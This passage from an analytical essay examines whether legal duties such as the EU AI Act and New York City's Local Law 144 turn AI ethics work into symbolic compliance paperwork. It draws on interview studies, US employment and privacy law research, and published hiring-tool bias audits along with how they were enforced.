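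The workshop's question also does not cover job applicants, who are the people the CV software can harm. Its users are recruiters, and although ethics work overlaps with improving the product, software that satisfies recruiters can still treat unemployed people badly. Most of the Act's protections for applicants are in Article 9, on risks to fundamental rights, and Article 10, on biased data. The start-up's staff rated their plans for both articles as low impact, and none of the actions in the final plan concerned unequal treatment of different groups. That may be reasonable for industrial software, but if a team at the CV firm ranked duties by their value to users and developers, it would put the duties that matter most to applicants near the bottom.

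These findings only partly support the second premise. The researchers recorded 42 hours of work on three tasks. Logging, which staff valued for its own sake, took 32 of those hours, and technical documentation took only about eight. However, the researchers chose those tasks as illustrations, and a company with no high-risk product had little reason to fear a fine. The CV firm can't leave documentation until last once the law bars it from selling its software without a complete file.

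Evidence may matter most before and after the engineering work, where developers have the least say. Whoever extracts the requirements can only pass on what the law contains, and whoever signs off mostly sees what the team has recorded.

### What people at other companies report

Interview studies cover more companies in less depth. Three deal with the AI Act itself. The oldest, *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024), reports interviews with 21 companies about the proposed Act, before its adoption. It found that most viewed the proposal favourably but needed more staff and information. These findings are mainly useful as history, because the text was still changing.

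Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven experts in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force, so these interviews too are mostly about expectations. The experts described reusing structures their companies had built for the GDPR and creating roles for AI compliance. They asked above all for clear definitions and instructions. Lawo and colleagues note that this moves attention from ethical decisions to clear legal requirements, and argue that companies need both because the law won't cover every case. One expert wanted to go further than the law, partly because an ethical reputation could attract customers. All seven were men living in Germany, and few had hands-on technical jobs.

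When Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies in September and October 2025, some were integrating the Act's requirements into daily development. Others were waiting until authorities were in place to enforce them, which the researchers call calculated non-compliance. One industrial engineering company described an internal debate about whether to go beyond compliance, wait, or do just enough to keep any penalty small. Its representative thought the last option was wrong. As described, the debate covered how much of the law to follow and when, but not whether a particular product was acceptable.

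Not everyone regards documentation as a burden. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment technology company Empion, told Hacker and colleagues that it had always been part of what her company considered "excellent engineering practice". Empion also said it had begun risk analyses early and built testing and transparency into its systems. Empion is a useful counterexample to the start-up because its products are much closer to the CV firm's. But Zerhusen was speaking on the record for a company that sells to employers, and had good reason to present it as well prepared. The German AI Association, an industry body, also supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, so the study may over-represent companies that wanted lighter rules. Civil society groups also took part and mostly defended the Act.

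Some practitioners may not start from ethical values. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on AI agents. Most rarely reasoned from the 12 values that earlier research had identified, though the researchers had expected them to. Many instead approached the questions through legal standards, company policy or the business practices of their own jobs. Some treated AI tools as neutral and left the ethical responsibility to the customer. If engineers commonly look for rules already, extracting requirements from a law gives them a new source of rules more than it replaces their ethical reasoning. The study can't show whether earlier laws had taught practitioners to think this way.

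### "Compliance theatre"

*Who Governs the Builders?*, by University of Manchester doctoral researcher Alessia Vlasceanu, draws on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. They also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to.

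Vlasceanu describes "ethical awareness without ethical agency" among engineers. They blamed tick-box compliance processes, deadlines, and rewards for speed over careful work, and said that raising concerns could damage a career. She calls the result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals an ethical commitment without consistently acting on it.

The problem at the start-up was different. Its developers had a say in the plan but saw little point in some of the duties, so explaining the purpose might help. Vlasceanu's engineers already understood the purpose, so a workshop would do little for them unless managers also gave them time and authority. If a company has both problems, its developers may fill in the paperwork mechanically while the safeguards they believe in are never scheduled as work.

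The findings don't establish that law is to blame, although the phrase "compliance theatre" suggests it. Earlier interviews found that deadlines and rewards for speed held ethics staff back before the Act existed. Compliance processes were only one of several obstacles, and many of them may have had nothing to do with AI law. The University of Manchester's summary does not give the number of interviews, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the results. It is still sensible for regulators to check, as the researchers advise, whether staff follow the safeguards and not only whether the documents exist.

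### Small firms and large ones

Large companies can divide the eight steps among specialists. The large companies in the study by Hacker and colleagues had begun to build compliance systems across several departments, with managers overseeing them. Smaller firms gave the work to people who already had other jobs. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance had worked with a machine learning developer who happened to be interested in regulation for about a year and a half. Zerhusen, whose own company was well prepared, thought full compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller firms because they lacked the resources.

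Customers can widen the gap between large and small suppliers. Some now choose large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply. Tiplu had also seen customers ask in tenders for a promise that a product met all legal requirements that might apply, now and in future. A small supplier may have to sign such a clause or lose the sale, while a large one can have its lawyers negotiate it.

Company size doesn't fully explain who struggles to comply, though, since a large company can have plenty of lawyers and still leave a particular team without one. The managing director of an insurance software company with fewer than 20 employees told Lawo and colleagues that large companies had the bigger problem, because they would have to produce so many documents and reports. An expert at an IT company with over 100,000 employees complained that specialist law firms had long waiting lists and that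 his side had no budget for them.

Among the practitioners whom Schrader and colleagues interviewed, a team's existing habits mattered more than its industry for adopting the guideline. Teams that already held regular reviews and used a definition of done could add the new duties to them, while other teams first had to create such routines. People in heavily regulated industries knew more about regulation but didn't find the guideline easier to adopt. The researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses because they are based on 11 interviews.

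The interviewees disagreed about the effect of size. A coach at a car company with more than 100,000 employees thought the items worked well in large organisations and that small teams needed something more individual. The head of a consultancy with fewer than 50 employees thought small teams might follow the items more faithfully because they were closer to the work. The CV firm shows how both could be right. It has no lawyer to interpret Article 9, but its ethics lead works alongside the data scientist who knows how to close the gap. In a large company, that knowledge might have to pass through several departments to reach anyone who could delay the release.

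## Symbolic compliance: what employment and privacy law showed

If an authority investigates the CV-screening firm, it will probably start with the compliance file. The third premise of the conversion claim is that regulators, courts and managers accept such evidence in place of results. Nobody can test this yet on the AI Act's high-risk duties, but researchers have studied it in American employment discrimination law since about 1990, and more recently in privacy law.

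### How company policies become the meaning of a law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race and sex, among other grounds. Fifty years later, workplaces were still very unequal. In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman (2016) argued that this was partly because courts had come to accept companies' own policies and procedures as proof that they obeyed the law. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning came from inside the organisations it regulated.

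The process starts with a vague law. Title VII, the employment section of the US Civil Rights Act, doesn't define discrimination or explain how employers can show they have avoided it. Human resources managers and lawyers therefore work out what the law requires of their company. They tend to define the task as avoiding lawsuits, which a company can do without treating anyone more equally. The sociologist Frank Dobbin writes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, his 2018 review of Edelman's book, that they also exaggerate the legal risk so that executives will pay for compliance measures.

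These experts then create structures such as anti-discrimination policies, diversity officer roles, and grievance procedures for employees who think a manager has treated them unfairly. Experts at different companies exchange ideas, and the structures spread until they look like a normal part of a well-run business.

After that, managers apply the law mainly through the structures. An employee with a complaint goes to the diversity officer, who works for the company, and in-house lawyers may hear the case under rules they wrote. This can change the aim of the law. Edelman found that compliance staff talked less about race and sex discrimination and more about "diversity", which could include differences in dress or communication style. If an employee sues anyway, the company's lawyers present the complaint procedure as evidence of good faith. Some employees' lawyers then advise their clients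 to drop the case.

Finally, courts defer to the structures. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Ari Waldman (2020) describes three steps in this process. Judges first mention that a company has a grievance procedure, later treat it as relevant evidence, and eventually accept its mere existence as enough to show that the company did not discriminate. In two 1998 decisions, the US Supreme Court made such procedures part of a formal defence against some harassment claims. The defence required that the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

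Symbolic compliance can occur without anyone lying, because the human resources manager and the judge may both sincerely believe in the grievance procedure. That makes it harder to detect than ethics-washing, where outsiders can compare a company's public claims with its conduct. The structures can also do some good. An anti-discrimination policy tells staff what the company expects of them, and it becomes a problem only when people treat it as proof that staff behaved accordingly.

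### What judges did with the policies

Edelman and her colleagues tested the last stage of the theory on court records. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study which side won. The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database that aims to include every federal decision. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure, from grievance procedures to employee handbooks.

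The researchers counted a judge as deferring only if the judge used a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. In a 1984 case, a hospital had dismissed a man in what it called a workforce reduction, although he was the only person to lose his job. An appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, noting that he had not used the grievance procedure. The hospital's personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless".

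In a case from 2000, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. Her employer's procedure required her to report it to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged both flaws but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Other judges looked more closely. In 1986 a power company defended its refusal to promote a woman by saying that her husband worked there and that it had a rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and she won.

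Judges deferred more often over time, in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found no deference in appeals court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. This timing fits Edelman's theory that structures spread among companies before courts accept them.

Employees also lost more often when judges deferred. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning at least in part, after controlling for the judge's politics, the type of claim and other factors. Employees won at least in part in 43% of the cases. For an employee who would otherwise have had that chance, one instance of deference corresponds to a chance of about 20%. The fall was only slightly larger when the judge had examined a structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined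 policy was almost as useful to an employer.

Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited its policies afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, but they have some evidence against it. The link remained when they compared decisions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in 450 opinions on requests to end a case without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

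Krieger and colleagues add that the direction of cause doesn't matter much to their argument, because employers will learn either way that those with policies tend to win. That is a good point, but the direction matters more for the third premise, because if judges had already made up their minds, the policy did not replace any other evidence.

Edelman co-wrote both tests of her own theory, and the sample ends in 1999. The students recorded whether a judge had examined a structure, but not whether it worked, so some judges may have deferred to structures that worked. Even so, the evidence for American employment law is strong, because it covers 35 years of judges' decisions and does not depend on interviews.

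Krieger and colleagues' evidence that the structures often fail comes from other research, including a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly. The study found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to raise the number of women and minorities in management, while agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion did raise it. In his review, Dobbin likewise contrasts today's system with that of the 1970s, when the government set standards for its contractors and enforced them. He co-wrote the 2006 study, so his review isn't independent support for it, but the finding is useful for judging the AI Act. A structure was more likely to work when it included a target and somebody outside the company checked whether it had been met.

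### Privacy law: two views of one profession

Waldman argues that the same process is happening in privacy law. He interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers, engineers and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and attended industry conferences and webinars. Duties such as "privacy by design" (considering privacy from the start of a product's development) were so unclear that professionals had to decide what they meant. Many treated privacy mainly as a risk to the company. They relied on checklists, training and paper trails, which spread from firm to firm.

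The third premise covers managers as well as courts. A former Google employee whom Waldman interviewed remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Accounts of AI development teams also describe box-ticking, but here a manager relied on the ticked boxes to let a product proceed, as the premise predicts.

Waldman's most detailed example concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator. Its 2011 settlement with Google required the company to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The first report, in June 2012, concluded that Google's privacy controls were working well enough. In the public version, the evidence consists almost entirely of Google's own statements. Waldman explains that the settlement allowed this because it required an assessment, which can rely on what managers assert, rather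 than an audit, in which the auditor examines the evidence independently.

The assessor accepted paperwork in place of results, but it is less clear that the regulator did. Despite the favourable report, Google agreed in August 2012 to pay a $22.5 million penalty to settle FTC charges that it had broken the same settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

Waldman thinks the process is incomplete in privacy law and that better rules and enforcement could still reverse it. His 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, extends the question to the GDPR, which also relies on in-house privacy staff to interpret the law and monitor compliance. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, the interviewer accepts that privacy law has significant shortcomings but considers many company privacy programmes "generally a good thing".

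Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favourable conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers, the senior managers responsible for how a company handles personal data, and chose people known as leaders in the field. According to Waldman's summary, these officers saw the law as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of other people's data, and some thought their main job was to keep the trust of customers, employees and society.

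Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers had real influence where the law was open-ended and the regulator was active. When no list of rules settles the matter, a privacy officer can have reason to ask what customers would object to, and an active regulator gives managers a reason to listen to the answer. If this is right, a legal duty can strengthen ethics work and vague wording may help, whereas Edelman's theory treats vague wording as the starting point of symbolic compliance.

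The researchers disagree partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to respected senior officers, while Waldman also spoke to engineers. He found that privacy officers tended to think about trust, but many engineers thought only about giving users choices. The engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and put speed first. Both accounts could be accurate for the same company. In a case of decoupling, a privacy officer may persuade the board to adopt an ambitious policy that has little effect on the people who design the product.

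The interviewees also had different reasons to slant their accounts. A well-known privacy officer will probably describe the job as important, while a former engineer has less reason to flatter the company. Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know how privacy officers understood their role and how much influence they had, while Waldman wanted to know whether the law protected users. Because both studies relied heavily on interviews, neither could measure how much personal data companies would have collected without their privacy staff.

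Who enforces the law may explain the rest of the difference. Enforcement of employment law depends largely on individuals who sue, many of whom have little money. In privacy law, companies had to consider a regulator that could investigate them on its own initiative. Waldman's criticism of the FTC's assessments suggests that even an active regulator can be easy to satisfy, but the Google penalty shows that companies can't rely on that.

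### The conditions for symbolic compliance under the AI Act

*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three factors that contribute to symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measures of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law. Dobbin gives an example from the same field. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress passed a law to hold executives responsible for fraud. Companies responded with new ethics codes, but consultants wrote them from a common template and they had no real force.

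The AI Act has all three factors. The right-hand column of the table lists predictions based on an analogy with American law, and nobody has observed any of them under the Act's high-risk rules.

| Condition | Already observable | Inferred by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous law | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" and data "sufficiently representative", but the Act gives no figures | Companies' own readings will become the accepted ones |
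| No clear measure of outcomes | Providers choose their own test thresholds | Authorities will check that a test took place more closely than what it found |
| Intermediaries | Lawyers, consultants, online compliance checkers and standards committees interpret the Act for companies | Their templates will spread until people mistake them for the law |

The AI Act is ambiguous in a different way from American employment law. Title VII did not require grievance procedures, so employers devised them and courts later accepted them. The AI Act requires a risk management process, a technical file and a quality management system. European legislators have therefore approved many of the structures in advance, but they also required that the remaining risk be acceptable, so the structures alone do not satisfy the law. Symbolic compliance is still a risk because the Act combines vague aims with detailed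 procedures, and Waldman argues that legal endogeneity arises under these conditions. An authority will struggle to show that a company missed the aim when the company can easily show that it followed the procedure.

The analogy with employment law is weakest when it comes to outcomes. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intentions. An authority can observe what the CV software does by running 1,000 test CVs through it and comparing the pass rates of men and women, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's past decision to reject someone.

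But a measurable outcome makes no difference if nobody has to act on it. Dobbin writes that American courts can overlook the fact that a company promotes men at twice the rate of women, as long as it requires diversity training and records performance ratings. The European authorities will have a better tool than those courts had, and the prediction in the table will be wrong if they use it.

The AI Act gives intermediaries a larger role in some areas than in others. Providers of hiring software assess their own products, so a lawyer, a consultant or an online checker may be the only outsider to interpret Article 9 for the CV firm until an authority gets involved. Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred more when plaintiffs had little power, and rejected job applicants have very little.

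### Hard law around soft standards

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" because its hard outer layer of binding duties and large fines surrounds a soft interior, where harmonised standards are meant to supply most of the detail. Kaminski and Selbst expect these standards to become the law in practice, since providers want certainty above all and the presumption of conformity offers it.

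If the standard for bias testing sets a minimum ratio between women's and men's pass rates, the CV firm must meet that ratio to get the presumption of conformity. If the standard requires only that the provider choose a suitable threshold and document the choice, the firm can write down 0.8 and get the same presumption. An authority that trusts the firm on that basis is making nearly the same inference as the judge who said that any reasonable policy would do. The main difference is that American judges came to make this inference gradually, over several decades, while the EU has written a version of it into the law.

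When Kaminski and Selbst wrote, nobody knew how specific the standards would be, but they thought the requirements would probably be a mixture of precise and vague. Their argument is therefore a forecast based on the Act's structure. They also object to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writing the standards, and call it "downright bizarre" to let such bodies decide questions about fundamental rights.

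The standard-setting process has public checks, as they acknowledge. The Commission can write its own specifications in some cases, including when a standard does too little for fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public interest required disclosing the ones in dispute. The Act also calls for consumer groups and other affected parties to take part in writing standards.

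Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will use its power firmly, since it is not a human rights body. They point out that the Court of Justice twice struck down data transfer agreements that the Commission had negotiated with the United States. Their account of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more encouraging. AI companies lobbied hard and had privileged access to drafts, but the Commission withstood the pressure and completed the Code.

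The Court of Justice may have fewer chances to correct mistakes under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a person whose data a company misuses can sue the company or complain to a data protection authority, and can take the authority to court if unsatisfied with its answer. The AI Act creates no general right to sue a provider, and national law determines whether anyone can sue the supervising authority. This removes the kind of lawsuit through which American courts came to defer to company policies, but a court could also have used such a lawsuit to order closer scrutiny. If deference develops in Europe, officials may defer by deciding not to pursue cases, and few people would read those decisions.

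Much will depend on which officials assess compliance. Many will work for agencies that specialise in product safety, and Kaminski and Selbst worry that such agencies know little about fundamental rights. But by late 2024 Italy had proposed using its cybersecurity agency instead, and Luxembourg and Malta had turned to their data protection authorities. Product safety expertise could also help, because inspectors who are used to testing whether a toy catches fire may be less impressed by a well-written policy than a judge would be.

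### Why the Act might work differently

The best argument against applying Edelman's theory to the AI Act is that product safety law gives officials ways to look beyond the paperwork. Authorities can start from the test results in the technical file. If the file and other checks are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system complies, Article 74 allows them to ask for its source code. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the risk. As written, these powers are the opposite of deference, because authorities can require a company to act even when its file is complete.

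These powers matter only if authorities use them. Testing software takes more staff, money and technical skill than reading a file, so an authority with a few inspectors and thousands of products to supervise will be tempted to investigate only when a file is missing. Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that this would also weaken the people inside companies who want to do more, since managers would have less reason to listen to them.

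In a dispute over automatically generated mobile phone bills, a court in Sofia asked the EU's Court of Justice about Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. It asked, among other things, whether a judge may demand the source code and algorithm behind the bills, which would let the judge examine the system itself and not only the company's paperwork. However, phone billing is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the case also relies on consumer law.

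The Act's main high-risk duties do not bind anyone until December 2027, so no court has yet accepted a company's compliance file as proof that it met them. The lack of such rulings is weak evidence that European courts will resist symbolic compliance. Edelman's team found no such deference in the American appeals courts until 1980, sixteen years after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. A similar delay under the AI Act would last into the 2040s.

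## Avoidance and narrow readings: when a bias audit became a legal duty

Companies are still waiting for the AI Act's high-risk duties to take effect, but New York City has enforced a narrower law of the same kind since July 2023. Local Law 144 made it compulsory to test hiring software for bias, which some ethics teams had already been doing by choice. The law is the closest available test of the claim that ethics work becomes compliance work, but it is an imperfect one because nobody counted how many employers tested their tools before it required them to.

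### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed the law in late 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then held two rounds of public comment on the rules and postponed the start twice. The department's page for employers and applicants, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three conditions for using such a tool: it must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates must have received notice.

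The auditor must be independent of the employer. Under New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021), applicants get at least ten business days' notice and can ask for a different selection process. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer can refuse this request unless another law entitles the applicant to a different process. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

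The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

Suppose two banks in New York buy the same CV-screening software. The software's score counts for 60% of the decision to interview someone at the first bank and 30% at the second, where a recruiter's own reading of the CV counts for the rest. Only the first bank needs an audit, although the same model scores both sets of applicants. The second bank's lawyers don't have to tell anyone that they concluded it didn't need one.

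### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor calculates each ratio by dividing the share of the group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. The table shows invented results for 1,000 applicants to the first bank.

| Sex | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
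|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Not given | 200 | 30 | 15% | Not calculated |

American federal agencies call the CV team's 0.8 threshold the four-fifths rule and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank complies by publishing its 0.83 and would also have complied with a published ratio of 0.4.

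The 200 applicants who didn't give their sex could change the result. Suppose 150 of them were women and 50 were men, and the tool selected 15 from each group. Counting all applicants, the women's selection rate would then be 115 out of 550, or about 21%, while the men's would stay at 30%, making the true ratio 0.70.

Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, the ratio between the two shares is 1, meaning the groups fare equally on this measure. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, they might be 15 men and 5 women, and the audit would not show this.

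A single ratio can also hide differences between jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers followed candidates through each stage, they found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 for shortlisting to jobs with mid-range salaries. They argue that a New York audit would have missed all five. This is a little unfair, because New York's rules cover the step where the tool selects people, not who eventually gets hired. But an audit that pooled all the jobs could still miss a gap in one salary band.

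The ratio also doesn't show whether the software finds suitable people. Software that rejected applicants at random would score close to 1. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, says the older legal question is whether the screening device measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to check this. It also doesn't require them to check for bias by age or disability, or against unemployed applicants, the group the CV firm's ethics lead worried about.

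### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the documents the law was meant to make public. The students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer, roughly as long as a determined applicant might search. The researchers checked the results and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which turned up two more reports.

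Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had done both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices. These figures may overstate how often employers in general post these documents, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that deliberately included companies they already knew had published an audit.

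The study doesn't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because the students couldn't tell from outside why an employer had no report on its website. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put its report somewhere the students didn't look. It might still be waiting for an auditor. Or it might never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and hidden the result.

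Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", when nobody outside a company can tell whether it complies. They could count the employers that had published something, but they couldn't calculate what share complied, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. *Applied and Filtered* overlooks this when it describes the 391 as "covered employers", since the study could not establish whether the law covered them.

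Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company published an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that carries the most weight in a decision.

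One employer told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The researchers see some hope in this, because it suggests the law makes employers consider whether they need the tools. It seems more likely that the employer wanted to avoid the audit duty, since it would presumably have stopped using the tools everywhere if it had judged them unacceptable. Applicants in other places still face the same software.

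### A reason not to publish

The published audits looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match these counts, but few ratios fall below 0.8 on either figure.) *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. People in the audit industry told the researchers that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

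If that is right, the public mostly sees the audits that went well. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that, before their study began, took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The company didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

Lawyers can have a sound reason to advise against publishing an audit. A bad ratio doesn't breach Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant or the EEOC could use it as evidence of discrimination under federal law. A year of daily violations at the top rate would bring a city penalty of $547,500, but a federal lawsuit can cost far more. The risk of federal enforcement has probably fallen since 2023. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against hiring practices that affect groups unequally. Private lawsuits are still possible.

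In New York, some employers seem to have decided that the paperwork itself was dangerous. The conversion claim's five premises, under which ethics work turns into paperwork, don't quite account for this. Before the law, a bank that found a ratio of 0.7 could fix the software and tell nobody. Now it must publish the result of the same test, so its lawyers may prefer not to test. Ethics work would then be lost with no gain in compliance. Nobody knows how often this happens, because auditors meet only the employers that hire them.

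### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the search, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

The researchers conclude that the audits don't fully evaluate bias. Many applicants' sex or race was missing, and the researchers found that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule if those applicants were included. Some audits used "test data" instead of real applicants' records. Others combined data in ways that readers couldn't separate.

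The rules let employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their records. In the earlier study, the 18 employers' reports included only 13 distinct ones because some employers had posted the vendor's report. If a hundred employers pooled their data and got a ratio of 0.9, a bank among them could publish that figure even if the software selected far fewer women for its own vacancies. The rules also allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, since ratios based on a handful of applicants can be extreme, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

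Employers often replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so checking whether a tool has become fairer requires a saved copy of the old report. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies and published them as a data set. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, so readers may want to check the team's judgements against that data.

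These studies give some support to the second premise, that legal duties steer work towards what a company can show evidence of. The law required a ratio, and employers published one, usually with little explanation. The fifth premise is harder to judge, because an employer that publishes ratios only for race and sex might be testing privately for age and disability, might have stopped doing so in 2023, or might never have started.

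### What the city checked

A regulator could have dealt with many of these problems by looking closely at the audits. But in a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

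The city agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results. One company may account for several of the 17, and nobody has established that each was a breach.

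Even so, this is the best support so far for the third premise, that regulators accept evidence in place of results. The city had a manual for enforcing the law and a technology office that could have helped, but its reviewers used neither. They seem to have checked whether an audit existed more than whether it was good. American judges came to treat grievance procedures in much the same way, but this took decades, whereas the city's reviewers did it within two years.

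The city took the 32 companies it examined from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It therefore examined companies that had at least tried to comply, and had little chance of catching an employer that had published nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to know whether a tool scored their CV or how much weight the score carried, so the city can infer little from the small number of complaints about how many employers break the law.

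Accounts differ on whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. The city's reply supports the auditors' reading, because it blamed a lack of resources rather than a lack of power. The city also said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because the agency had hardly looked for any.

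The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to examine audits more closely, check that employers renew them every year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, research why it received so few complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

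That may change under the city's new leadership. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the agency's commissioner in 2026. That April, Gibson Dunn advised companies to reassess their compliance strategies in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), in which the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

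Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to say the risk is rising. Levine's early priorities also include personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and hiring audits will compete with those for staff. A penalty against an employer that published a poor audit, or none, would be better evidence of change than a bigger budget.

### Avoision and the AI Act

New York's second bank did nothing illegal when it gave the software's score a 30% weight. But if it chose that figure to escape the audit, and recruiters tend to follow the score anyway, it defeated the law's purpose. Legal scholars call such conduct "avoision", a blend of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

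Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for places in the AI Act where companies might do the same. They counted a manoeuvre as avoision if it kept to the letter of the Act, worked against its intent, and saved the company money. They cited an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so the savings could be large. They sorted the manoeuvres into three tiers.

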